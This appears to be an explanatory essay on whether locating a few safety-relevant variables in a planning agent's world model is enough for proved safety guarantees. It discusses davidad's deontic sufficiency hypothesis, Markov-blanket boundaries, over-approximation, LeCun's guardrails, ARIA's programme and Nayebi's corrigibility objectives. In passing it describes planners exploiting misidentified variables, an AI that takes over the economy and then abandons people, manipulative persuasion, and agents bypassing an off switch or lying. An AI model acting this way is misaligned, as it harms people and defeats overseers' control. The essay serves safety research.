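# Whether identifying a few safety-relevant variables is enough for AI safety guarantees

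## The question and the ideas it rests on

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a proved statement that, under listed assumptions, some bad event cannot happen or has at most a stated probability. Several research programmes seek such guarantees for planning agents, which use a learned model of the world to predict what each possible action would lead to, then pick the action that scores best on an explicit objective. The bad events are described in human terms, such as harm to a person or the acquisition of resources, but the model consists of unlabelled numbers produced by training. Before anyone can prove anything about harm, they have to identify what in the model represents it, and researchers disagree about how much of this matching a guarantee needs. Some think that correctly identifying a handful of variables is enough, even if the rest of the model is not understood. Others think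 that a guarantee over a few variables protects only those few, that a capable planner can cause damage through all the others, and that a guarantee therefore needs a full translation between human concepts and the model's own.

### An agent that plans inside a model

These agents have four parts. An encoder turns the sensor readings so far into a list of numbers, which serves as the agent's current state. A world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. It can take its own output as input, so it can predict the results of a long sequence of actions without the agent carrying them out. An objective scores the predicted futures. A planner tries many action sequences in the world model, picks the one with the best score, and usually carries out only the start of it before planning again.

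In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the encoder as zₜ = e(hₜ), where hₜ is the history of observations and actions and zₜ is the state. Their world model, slightly shortened here, is a probability distribution p(zₜ₊₁, cₜ | zₜ, aₜ) over the next state and a safety cost cₜ, given the present state and an action aₜ. The entries of zₜ are latent variables, which the model infers from observations rather than observing directly. Wang and colleagues treat zₜ as a learned summary of the past, not as the physical state of the world. Whether the summary is good enough depends on what one wants to know from it.

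*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a current system whose encoder cuts each camera image into 256 patches and represents each patch with 1,280 numbers, or about 328,000 numbers per image. The planner scores an action sequence by the distance between the predicted final numbers and the numbers for a picture of the goal, so no human concept enters the score. Interest in such designs is growing. Yann LeCun left Meta to build world models at a startup called AMI, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). But a hand-written safety rule cannot read these lists of numbers. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) points out that models that predict in latent space produce no readable picture, and that their latent vectors are opaque to any downstream component that has not learned to read them.

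A hypothetical warehouse robot moves pallets, and its state is 512 unlabelled numbers. Its owners want a guarantee that it will not injure anyone. The human concept "a worker is injured" may match a single number that jumps whenever someone gets hurt and at no other time. It may instead match a combination of, say, sixty numbers, none of which means injury by itself. It may also match nothing in the state, which could happen if training rewarded the model only for predicting where pallets end up. A man sitting on the floor with a broken ankle blocks a pallet just as well as a man sitting there eating lunch, so the encoder may give both scenes the same 512 numbers. No method of reading the state could then tell them apart. Wang and colleagues describe this as a gap between task sufficiency and safety sufficiency, because a state can hold everything the agent needs for its job and still lack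 a variable it needs for choosing safely.

How often real models fall into the hopeless case is an open question. *LeWorldModel* (2026) gives some encouragement, since probes of that small model, trained from raw pixels, find meaningful physical structure in its latent space. But representing injury would take much more than physical structure. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that designers of world models do not typically try to represent safety-relevant meanings explicitly, and that safety constraints and operating assumptions are often outside the model.

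### Three safety devices and what they refer to

Researchers have three classical devices for making a planning agent safe, and each needs something different from the model.

A safety predicate is a yes-or-no condition on states or histories of the world model that the agent must never violate, such as "no worker is injured". For this predicate, somebody has to specify exactly which region in the space of the 512 numbers corresponds to a worker being injured.

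An impact penalty lowers an agent's score on its objective when the agent changes the world, or what anyone can achieve in it, more than a baseline would, such as the robot standing still. Designers can define the penalty without mentioning injury, but they need to choose the baseline and a way to measure change, either as a distance between states or as a change in how achievable a set of goals is.

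A conservative objective makes the agent choose cautiously where it is uncertain, for example by assuming the worst plausible case. It must refer to a set of plausible world models or goals, and it cannot guard against anything worse than the worst case in that set.

The impact penalty still needs a way to weight different changes, even though it seems easier because nobody has to find injury among the numbers. If it uses a plain distance over 512 unlabelled numbers, a broken leg counts only by how far it moves those numbers, and a relocated shelf may well move them further.

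### Full translation and partial identification

An ontology is the set of things and quantities that a person or a model uses to describe the world. Ours includes workers, ankles and pallets, while the robot's consists of 512 numbers. The ontology identification problem is to take something we have specified in our ontology and find whatever corresponds to it in the model's. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two difficulties. The first, unknown substrate, is that we may not know what the thing is ultimately made of. Nobody can yet explain chronic pain in terms of nerves and cells, for example. The second, unknown representation, is that we may know what we mean but be unable to find it in the agent's model. The warehouse owners mostly face the second difficulty, because they can recognise a broken ankle when they see one but not when it is represented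 as a list of numbers.

A full translation would solve the whole problem. It expresses every human concept we care about, such as injury, fatigue, theft, blocked exits or spoiled goods, as a function of the model's 512 numbers. Partial identification is an easier aim, which is to correctly locate only some chosen variables and leave the rest uninterpreted. For the robot, it might stop at a single function f(z) that equals 1 in states where a worker is injured and 0 in all others.

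*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks safety specifications, which are mathematical descriptions of which effects are acceptable, from level 0, where there is no specification, to level 7, where the specification captures everything humans might want in any context. Level 4 comes close to partial identification. The specification is a logical formula overall, but some of its terms are uninterpreted neural networks that have learned to link certain human concepts to physical states. Much of the dispute is about whether a specification at around this level is enough for safety guarantees.

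Economists use "partial identification" in a different sense, which Manski (2026) sets out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. They call a quantity partially identified when data and assumptions together confine it to a range that is narrower than all that is logically possible but wider than one value. Suppose cameras film 90 per cent of the warehouse's shifts, and 2 per cent of the filmed shifts include an injury. Filmed shifts with injuries then make up 1.8 per cent of all shifts. Anywhere from none to all of the unfilmed shifts might include an injury, so the true rate lies between 1.8 and 11.8 per cent. The width of the range equals the share of missing data, so ten more years of footage from the same cameras would not narrow it. Assuming that unfilmed shifts resemble filmed ones gives a single figure, 2 per cent, but that assumption may be wrong, for instance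 if the cameras fail in the dusty corner where people trip. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" states that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

In the debate about guarantees, partial identification means locating variables. The economists' sense of the term also matters, because a world model has to predict the results of actions that nobody took, and the data never include those results. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) applies this point to simulators that predict how a real process would respond to interventions. It shows that even an infinitely large record of what people did and what happened next cannot certify that such a simulator is right without further assumptions, for example about how people chose their actions.

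Suppose the warehouse robot's model learns from the logs of human forklift drivers, who drove fast through aisle 3 on 30 per cent of their trips and never hit anyone. They sped up only when they heard no footsteps, but the logs contain no sound, so the model may well learn that speed in aisle 3 is harmless. The logs alone show only that, had the drivers always gone fast, between 0 and 70 per cent of trips would have led to an injury, because the 70 per cent of trips driven slowly carry no evidence about going fast. A randomised trial would settle the question, but it would be unethical because it would involve speeding past workers. Cornish and colleagues propose using ranges like this one to catch bad simulators, since a prediction outside the range is certainly wrong. This check can't catch every error, because a wrong prediction can also fall inside the range.

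So someone can locate the injury variable perfectly and still get wrong predictions of its value, and tight bounds on all 512 numbers don't help someone who doesn't know which of them represent injury.

### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee of this kind is a conditional statement that if the variables mean what we think and the model covers reality, the bad event has probability at most p. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, build it from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which is a procedure that proves or bounds how well the agent meets the specification. In their formal definition, the specification takes the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and the world model as inputs, but not the world itself, and returns a number between 0 and 1. For the robot, the verifier proves something like "within the model, the chance that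 f(z) = 1 at any of the next n steps is at most p". This is a mathematical fact about the model, and it applies to the warehouse floor only if those two conditions hold.

It can fail in three places: the list of variables, their location in the model, and the model's coverage.

A gap in the list doesn't make any premise false. The robot can satisfy its guarantee, injuring nobody, while it stacks pallets against the fire exit and leaves a shipment of vaccines in the sun. Access to the exit and the condition of the vaccines are omitted variables, things people care about that appear in neither the agent's objective nor its constraints. The proof is still valid and p is still small, but neither covers these variables.

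A mistake about location does falsify a premise. Imagine that in the training data every injury brought a first-aider in a green vest into view, and that number 207, which everyone took to track injury, actually tracks green vests. The agent then satisfies its predicate with any plan that hurts a worker where no first-aider will come. Testing on ordinary shifts would not reveal this, because vests and injuries go together there. Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. It can also favour plans for which a variable is misread, because a planner that compares thousands of plans has thousands of chances to find one that the variable wrongly marks as safe. An error rate measured in ordinary operation therefore does not limit the error rate among the plans the planner selects.

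Coverage is about whether the model allows for what can really happen. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to include every future effect that bears on the specification, but it need not be a complete model of the world. Where feasible, they want it to over-approximate those effects, which means allowing everything that can really happen and possibly more, so that what is safe in the model is safe in reality. Because people are hard to predict, they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check all of them. A robot whose model lets any worker step in any direction at any moment will be slow, but its proofs do not depend on guessing what workers will do. This only works for events that the model can express. If the model cannot represent a shelf collapsing, the planner will report no collapsing shelves whether or not a shelf could really collapse.

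Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for a model that is sometimes wrong. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A robot that makes one decision a second takes 28,800 steps in an eight-hour shift. If ε is one in a million, the probability of a safe shift is at least 97.2 per cent. Raising that minimum to 99.9 per cent would require an ε of about one in 29 million. The real probability may be much higher, since most errors in a model injure nobody. But the formula requires a value for ε, and for actions outside the data that value rests on the kind of assumption that Manski and Cornish and colleagues warn about.

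Partial identification, even when it succeeds completely, only locates the chosen variables in the agent's model. A full translation would also let people write down everything they care about in terms the agent uses. It would not add concepts the model lacks, but it would expose some of these gaps, because a concept with no counterpart in the model would have no translation.

Researchers have argued in four ways that less than a full translation can be enough. Some think that a few safety predicates suffice, a conjecture known as the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. Others would protect human control over the agent, so that people can correct whatever else goes wrong. A third group relies on impact penalties, which seem to need no list of variables, and a fourth on caution broad enough to cover what nobody has identified. Critics reply to all four that omitted variables undo the guarantee.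 The disagreement rests on three disputed points: whether harm and resource acquisition are each a single variable, whether learned models contain the variables that matter, and whether anyone can locate a few variables without translating the rest.

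## The view that a few safety predicates are enough

The first view is that a short list of prohibitions can keep people safe from a powerful AI system, even if nobody writes down everything that people value. Its most exact form is the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means about duties and prohibitions), proposed by David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as davidad and is the Dalrymple of Dalrymple and colleagues.

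### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), conjectures that some set of features of finite trajectories is enough for safety, and that humans can understand these features. A finite trajectory is a sequence of states and actions that comes to an end, such as everything that happens in the warehouse during one shift. Each feature takes a value in (−∞, 0], so 0 is the best possible score and there is no limit to how bad a score can get. The hypothesis then makes two claims. If all the features are near 0, we can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable, meaning that humanity avoids extinction and comparable disasters. And it is feasible, with high probability, to hold the features at 0 using technology that science puts within our reach.

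For the warehouse robot, one feature could be minus the number of injuries in a shift, so that a shift with two injuries scores −2. The score is capped at 0 so that a planner that reaches 0 has no reason to keep optimising, whereas a planner that maximises the workers' health can always look for further improvements. Dalrymple and colleagues rule out unbounded specifications for the same reason. The features describe whole trajectories because, as davidad's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) points out, a planner that looked only at final states could accept any harm along the way if the final state was good.

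davidad expects the features to express some property Q that lies in a "vast moral gulf" between two extremes. All the principles that humanity would endorse on full reflection imply Q, and Q implies that the AI does not kill everyone. So Q asks for much less than human values as a whole and for more than bare survival.

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which davidad proofread, illustrates his view with an example from acoustics. Someone who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the sound pressure level below 80 decibels. The limit works without classifying the sounds, even for music that nobody has written yet, because sound damages the ear through its pressure. The example carries over to AI only if there is a similar variable that every route to catastrophe has to affect. We know from physiology that pressure is the relevant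 variable for hearing, but it's a conjecture that extinction has one.

Davidad also doesn't expect the list to last. Kolly and Segerie report optimism about finding conditions that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody finds a better solution. They warn that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky, because the AI would greatly influence the world all that time. The original post was much more ambitious and imagined running the top-level policy for decades. The later plan includes a shutdown timer, which makes the agent's reward negative if it keeps running past a deadline that might be a week away. After the shutdown, people can revise the list. *A list of core AI safety problems* notes that this works only if the first list is good enough to leave most people physically and mentally intact.

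The hypothesis assumes a lot about the world model. In davidad's plan, AI systems would draft the model from existing science, and humans would check it and discard whatever they could not understand. The variables would already be labelled, so nobody would have to work out which of them represent injury, as they would with an opaque learned model like the robot's 512 numbers. That such a model can be accurate enough is a separate conjecture, the scientific sufficiency hypothesis, which davidad finds much more plausible than extracting what an end-to-end network has learned.

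The list of predicates is short, but translating them into physical terms would take an enormous amount of work. Kolly and Segerie call building the model one of the most ambitious scientific projects in human history. davidad thinks it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, which a later reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post found very implausible. *A list of core AI safety problems* concedes that even the absence of catastrophe is hard to specify, mainly because it is hard to link high-level human concepts to the physical mechanisms through which an AI can act. Anyone who cites davidad for the claim that a few variables are enough should also mention this work.

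### Boundaries

davidad's main candidate for the features is a measure of whether the AI has broken through anyone's boundary. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Andrew Critch gave the idea its mathematical form in October 2022 by defining boundaries as directed Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once you know the values of the blanket, learning more about the outside tells you nothing further about the inside. A person's blanket is roughly their skin and senses: a siren three streets away affects a worker's mood only by way of her ears.

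In a comment, davidad explains that the blanket is a division within a causal model, not a surface in physical space. The test for whether an AI has pierced the worker's boundary compares two models of her. In the first, the outside world can affect her inner state only through the usual channels, such as sight, speech and food. The second has the same variables but lets anything outside affect anything inside. Her boundary is intact as long as both models predict her equally well. If a forklift crushes her ankle, the first model starts to predict her badly and the second does not. The violation is the amount by which the AI's action widened this gap in predictive accuracy.

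This test gives definite answers in some odd cases. Ordinary speech doesn't pierce a boundary, but a sound loud enough to cause damage does. Walling someone in with concrete probably does too, because the usual model of a person includes the ability to walk to the next street, but pouring more concrete around someone already trapped doesn't, because it adds no prediction error. Failing to help someone never counts as piercing a boundary.

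A system that prevents violations of the blanket could prevent deaths from bullets and viruses, because both cross it from outside. A tumour grows inside the blanket, so it kills without a violation, while an AI that went in to remove it would commit one. Kolly and Segerie quote davidad's conclusion that the approach would work against violence and pandemics but probably not against cancer. davidad accepts this because the aim is only to make existential safety highly probable, and cancer doesn't threaten the species.

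Surgery is a harder case because it crosses a boundary with the patient's consent. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), davidad grants that an overzealous protector of boundaries would prevent surgery. Critch's idea of boundary protocols would handle consent, but davidad does not yet see how to work out the mathematics. A reader asks how much alcohol a person may serve someone before it counts as a violation, and whether euthanasia is always one.

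davidad agrees in the same dialogue that boundaries alone are not sufficient. The list also needs a handful of constructive goals, such as clean water, food and breathable air. Psychological harm is a further gap, which davidad calls a weak point of the concept: advertising of the familiar kind probably stays within the boundary, and superhuman persuasion may need a rule of its own. One blunt option is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all, and to have weaker supervisory AIs reject any action that carries a message. By now the list contains boundaries, consent, water, food, air and persuasion. That is still short, but it has grown every time somebody has examined it.

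### Why a proof can ignore what nobody has identified

davidad's plan fits into the wider framework of Guaranteed Safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues grade its world models and verifiers, like its specifications, by how much safety they would give. World models range from none at all, through trained black-box simulators, to models that experts have fully audited and models with a formal proof that they abstract correctly from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. A strong guarantee needs level 8 or above, where one at least knows how much of the state space the tests have left uncovered. The agent itself can remain a black box.

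Dalrymple and colleagues add that an incomplete model need not even be precise about the things it does predict. Over-approximation makes this possible.

Write the state of the world as (x, u), where x contains the few identified variables and u is everything else. The safety predicate P mentions only x. In reality, the next value of x depends on the present x, the action a and the unidentified rest, so x′ = F(x, a, u). The modellers do not know u and may not even know what sort of thing it is. They choose a set U of values that it might have, and replace the single prediction by a set of predictions:

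G(x, a) = { F(x, a, u) : u ∈ U }

If the real u lies in U, the real next x lies in G(x, a). The same is true at each later step, so after n steps the real x is still one that the model allows. If the verifier proves that P holds for every x the model allows, P holds for the real one. Where the agent's choice of action also depends on u, the verifier has to check every action the agent might choose. G also has to be wide enough to cover uncertainty about F, which nobody knows exactly. The proof uses u only through the set U, so nobody has to name u, predict it or find it inside a network.

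In a simple example, a robot arm slides towards a line it must not cross, because a worker stands behind it. The model has two variables, the distance d to the line and the speed v. The arm weighs 5 kg, and its brake applies a force of 100 newtons. The gripper holds a closed box that nobody has weighed, so the modellers allow for any load from 0 to 20 kg.

With a load of m kilograms, the arm needs v²(5 + m)/200 metres to stop. At 2 metres per second, that is 10 centimetres with an empty gripper and 50 centimetres with a 20 kg load. The verifier must allow for the heaviest load, so it permits a speed only if v²/8 is no greater than the distance d to the line. An arm that follows this rule can always stop before the line, whatever is in the box. This holds even if the box is full of water and leaks as it moves, because the load stays between 0 and 20 kg.

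However, the verifier also blocks many safe actions. If the box really weighs 5 kg and the arm is 40 centimetres from the line, the arm could safely move at 2.8 metres per second, but the verifier limits it to 1.8. Each further unknown makes the verifier more restrictive. If the brake may have worn, leaving its force anywhere from 50 to 100 newtons, the worst-case stopping distance at 2 metres per second doubles to one metre. With no upper limit on the load, the worst-case stopping distance is infinite and the arm is not allowed to move.

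If a scale shows that the box weighs between 4 and 6 kg, the arm with a good brake needs at most 22 centimetres to stop from 2 metres per second. Identifying this extra variable lets the arm move faster, but the arm was already safe. The best argument for the view that a few variables are enough is that once people have located the variables in P, further translation makes the agent more useful but adds nothing to the guarantee.

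The guarantee holds only if U covers reality. If someone puts a 35 kg engine part in the gripper, an arm that the verifier has cleared to move at 1.8 metres per second when it is 40 centimetres from the line needs 64 centimetres to stop, so it overshoots the line by 24 centimetres. The modellers didn't need to know what was in the box, but they did need to know that it could not weigh more than 20 kg, which is also knowledge about the unidentified part of the world. They can ensure this by building a gripper that can't lift more. It is much less clear how anyone would justify such a limit for everything that a powerful AI might set off in a society. The model also still omits the contents of the box, so hard braking may break crystal glasses without violating P.

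davidad is frank about the price and considers paralysis, in which the AI does nothing, the most likely way for the approach to fail. Some valuable tasks could escape it, such as robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only from a strict script. But davidad admits that these tasks might fall short of ending the acute risk period, the time in which somebody could build a catastrophic AI, and ending it is the purpose of the whole plan.

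Over-approximation comes from model checking, a field of computer science in which a program examines every state that software or hardware can reach. Real systems have far too many states for this, so engineers group them into a smaller, abstract model. For example, they might replace all the possible lengths of a queue with "empty" and "not empty". The abstraction is sound if every step the real system can take has a counterpart in the abstract model. The checker then can't miss a possible violation, though it may report one that can't happen in the real system. If it does, the engineers divide the states more finely and try again. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same notion of a sound abstraction for their most rigorous learned or hand-built world models.

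A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* doubted that this approach could scale, since the real world has uncountably many states and any grouping of them loses precision. In reply, davidad pointed to interval MDP abstraction, which gives each transition between groups a range of probabilities. If the chance of a step into danger lies between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, the verifier uses 0.3. The resulting bound is sound but may be too loose for any policy to pass. In that case the AI's plan never leaves its box, and the result is a useless system rather than runaway growth in AI capability. Still, davidad does not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well without powerful AI to guide the search for proofs. Kolly and Segerie report rapid progress on verifying neural networks, from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. For agents that learn by trial and error,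 however, the methods still worked only in simple environments.

### LeCun's guardrails

Yann LeCun also wants to make planning agents safe with a limited set of conditions, but would put them inside the planner. LeCun (2024) asks for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In the current version of the proposal, which LeCun (2026) presented in a lecture at Brown University, the agent searches for actions that accomplish its task subject to safety constraints, implemented as guardrail objectives. This design is attractive because the agent can act only through search, and every search includes the guardrails, whereas someone may persuade a chatbot to act against its training.

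How much a guardrail protects depends on whether it is a penalty that rewards can outweigh or a strict constraint. If the warehouse robot earns 10 points for each pallet and loses 100 for speeding past a worker, speeding once raises its score if it lets the robot move eleven extra pallets. Under a strict constraint, no number of extra pallets would justify speeding. LeCun's wording fits both readings, since "guardrail objectives" suggests penalties and "subject to" suggests constraints.

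The better-known objection concerns what the guardrails would refer to. LeCun first set out the architecture in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which includes a module called the intrinsic cost that works loosely like innate drives in people. Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that the design might lead to AI that is controllable and even kind, as LeCun hopes, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem centred on this module.

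The module is contentious because engineers can't easily hard-wire a cost for every harm. They can do it for overheating, because a temperature sensor supplies the number. But no sensor measures injury, and they have to write the formula for its cost before training has given the numbers in the world model any meaning. So either the guardrails cover only what sensors measure directly, or someone has to find injury in the learned state. Researchers who train safety filters on latent states are attempting the second. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes that uses LeCun's name for the design, suggests changes to the architecture that might address the problem.

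LeCun can get a world model easily, by training it, but its variables are unlabelled. davidad starts with labelled variables but has to find a way to build the model. A short list of predicates would be most useful in a model that is easy to build and already has labels for the variables the guardrails need, and neither approach provides one.

### Whether a finite list can be enough

Some critics reject the whole approach because they think no finite list of prohibitions can ensure safety. One of their examples is an AI that kills people without physically attacking anyone. It takes over the entire economy, waits until people no longer know how to run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive.

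The objection fails as a point of logic, because one condition can exclude infinitely many outcomes. The 80-decibel limit excludes every deafening sound without listing any of them. davidad gives essentially this answer. The aim is to find a property Q that conservatively implies limits on some of the most important bad things, without enumerating bad outcomes or capturing all human values. Q is probably a combination of many properties, and it includes a minimum of good things, such as everyone having access to enough resources to maintain at least their previous standard of living. davidad compares Q to the law, whose increasingly formal bright-line rules seem to have done much to reduce bad behaviour even though no legal code contains all of morality.

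The minimum standard of living covers the case of the AI that abandons the economy, provided the collapse happens within the trajectory that the verifier examines. The features cover finite trajectories, which might last a week under the later plan. People could lose the skills to run their economy over ten years without a violation in any single week. davidad answers that a short horizon also removes the motive for betrayal, since an agent whose rewards stop after a week gains nothing from a scheme that takes ten years to succeed. That helps against deliberate betrayal, but less against a dependence on AI that nobody planned.

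The comparison with law is weaker than it looks, because courts can extend a statute to a trick its drafters never thought of, and most people aren't searching thousands of plans for one that satisfies the letter of the law. A planner does search that way, so a specification may need to be highly accurate, as Dalrymple and colleagues warn. Their proposal includes a partial remedy, in which AI assistants would look for scenarios that satisfy the list but leave people unhappy with the result. Human reactions to simulated outcomes would be used only to find forgotten properties. The agent would not be optimising for those reactions, so it would have no incentive to fool the people who give them.

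Persuasion is probably the hardest catastrophe to put on the list. A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* describes AI-driven propaganda that leaves all of humanity effectively insane, and argues that no one could specify this catastrophe without first settling what people ought to believe. davidad's response again relies on over-approximation. He proposes a world model with a high degree of Knightian uncertainty about human behaviour, meaning that it allows many possible reactions without assigning them probabilities. The system then can't count on a plan that depends on persuading people, because the model also allows them to ignore the attempt. A penalty for pushing the world away from its usual course gives the system another reason to leave people alone. The commenter was not convinced, and asked how to define that penalty so that the agent can still do its job, since everything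 it does will affect the future in some way. davidad also concedes that someone could misuse the system by replacing the vague model of people with a detailed one of how their brains respond to language.

The dispute is about feasibility. A robot that never moves can easily satisfy any list of safety predicates, but davidad wants a system capable enough to protect the world from other people's AI. The reviewer who doubted the comparison with the Large Hadron Collider considered a provably safe robot factory a minimal test of whether the approach is useful, and found it quite implausible that anyone could build and run one this way.

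### What became of ARIA's programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) hired davidad to pursue these ideas. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme has a budget of £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

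Most of that plan has changed. In November 2025 the programme cancelled its machine-learning strand. davidad explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it would probably have selected no team, because general-purpose AI models were about to acquire the needed abilities anyway. The strand's £18 million went into software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of cyber-physical projects, which would have applied guarantees to systems acting in the physical world, and turned to cybersecurity. It said rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann took over as director and davidad became a technical advisor.

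In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. Robots in human environments now appear only in an appendix of possible applications. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and work from the first round continues. One team has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. But a small demonstration of the original idea has been slow to come. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* had suggested a toy version based on the video game Super Mario. About two years later, one of the post's co-authors reviewed it and called the complete lack of prototypes their main reason for not recommending such plans to policymakers.

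ARIA made the change because of the pace of AI and the state of international politics, so the change is not evidence against the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. The new work will not test the hypothesis either. In 2025 davidad's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids. A firewall's predicates refer to things like packets and keys, which engineers define exactly, so nobody has to look for them in a learned model. A flawless firewall would show that AI can make proofs easy to produce, but we would learn very little about whether anyone can write "no worker is injured" as a predicate.

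## The view that protecting human control is enough

The list of safety predicates kept growing because people keep thinking of more things that can go wrong. Other researchers would instead identify the variables that people need in order to correct the system, such as whether the off switch works and whether the agent waits for approval. If the warehouse robot leaves vaccines in the sun, a guarantee about injuries won't protect them, but a manager who notices the crates and can stop the robot may save the shipment, even though nobody wrote a rule about vaccines. On this view, people handle the omitted variables, and the guarantee only has to protect their ability to step in.

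Researchers call a system that accepts correction corrigible. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed five criteria for corrigibility. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing the off switch, and doesn't try to get the switch pressed. It also ensures that any agents it creates respect shutdown commands, and it otherwise does its job. None of these criteria requires a definition of injury. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has stated the view in exact mathematical terms. One of his results concerns why the list of objectives should be short, and another concerns which objectives should be on it.

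### Why the list should be short

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Nayebi models alignment as a conversation. There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, each of which gives every possible state of its task a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the state, exchange messages and update. They agree on an objective once any two of them expect scores within ε of each other, except with some small probability. Nayebi proves that in some cases, whatever protocol they use, they must exchange at least on the order of

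M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. Perfect rationality and unlimited computing power don't lower this minimum. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people need to agree on a small M.

Nayebi's worst-case result shows that agreement requires this much communication for some objectives and beliefs, not that human values are among them. The amount is also modest for any list of objectives that people could write. With two agents and an ε of 1 per cent, five objectives need about 133 bits, ignoring a constant factor, and a million objectives need about 3 megabytes. The amount becomes prohibitive only if M is astronomically large, for example if every possible state needs its own objective. In an online discussion of the work, a commenter suggested that a model could learn most of what it needs to know about human values from its training data, so that people would only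 have to point to them. Nayebi answered that the model would still have to acquire those bits during training. The commenter agreed, but noted that training data contains about 10¹⁵ bits and that some bits are much easier to acquire than others.

A further theorem gives a better reason to prefer a few simple variables. Nayebi proves that, for a certain class of protocols, the minimum also grows in proportion to D, the number of states in an objective's task. If each of the warehouse robot's 512 numbers could only be on or off, an objective that depended on all of them would have a D of about 10¹⁵⁴. An objective about whether the off switch works might need only a few states. Choosing objectives that depend on few variables therefore reduces the minimum far more than cutting a thousand objectives to five.

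### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five objectives and tests them in a version of the off-switch game. The agent and a person each see part of the situation. The agent sends a message, then either bypasses the switch and acts, waits for approval, or shuts itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it act or turns it off. The agent maximises the weighted sum α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅ of the scores below. The weights are illustrative.

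| Objective | Score | Weight | What someone has to identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself off | 1 | The agent's own move |
| Switch access | Minus the change in the probability that the switch works | 0.7 | Whether the switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every sentence it sends is true, otherwise −1 | 0.5 | What each sentence means |
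| Low impact | Minus the average change in some auxiliary quantities | 0.1 | Each auxiliary quantity |
| Task reward | Between −B and B | 0.01 | The task |

The low-impact term adapts attainable utility preservation, an impact penalty based on how far an action changes what is achievable.

The proof works by swapping moves. Suppose a policy sometimes acts without asking, and replace each of those moves with waiting. The deference score rises from −1 to +1, which is worth 2α₁. At worst, the swap also turns a true message into a lie, takes the low-impact score from 0 to −1 and takes the task reward from B to −B. The net gain is still at least

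Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅.

If Δ₁ is positive, the original policy was not optimal. Replacing lies with truths gives a second margin, Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅. Replacing high-impact messages with low-impact ones gives a third, Δ₃ = −c_min·α₄ − 2Bα₅, where c_min is the mildest negative score the low-impact term can take. When all three margins are positive, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells only truths, scores 0 on impact, and does its task as well as it can within those limits. The weight on switch access appears in none of the margins because an agent that waits can't disable the switch in this game.

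It is no surprise that an agent that earns most of its score by waiting will wait. The theorem is more useful for what it implies about mistakes. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned version of the total score, and ε_ctrl the amount by which the planner falls short of the best policy. Nayebi counts it as a failure if the agent acts without approval, shuts itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact, and proves that

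probability of failure ≤ C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃.

With the weights in the table, and with B = 1 and c_min = −1, the margins are 0.88, 0.88 and 0.08, so C is about 14.8. If both errors are 0.001, the bound for a single decision is 7.4 per cent. To lower the bound to 0.1 per cent, both errors would have to be about 0.0000135. Most of C comes from the third margin, which is small because the low-impact weight is only ten times the task weight.

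The formula is valid but looser than necessary. Nayebi measures the planner's shortfall against the true objectives, so the shortfall already includes the effect of modelling errors. An engineer could only measure it against the learned objectives. If it is measured that way, the same proof works with 2ε_model in place of 4ε_model, and the bound falls to 4.4 per cent.

### What the agent has to learn, and what people have to notice

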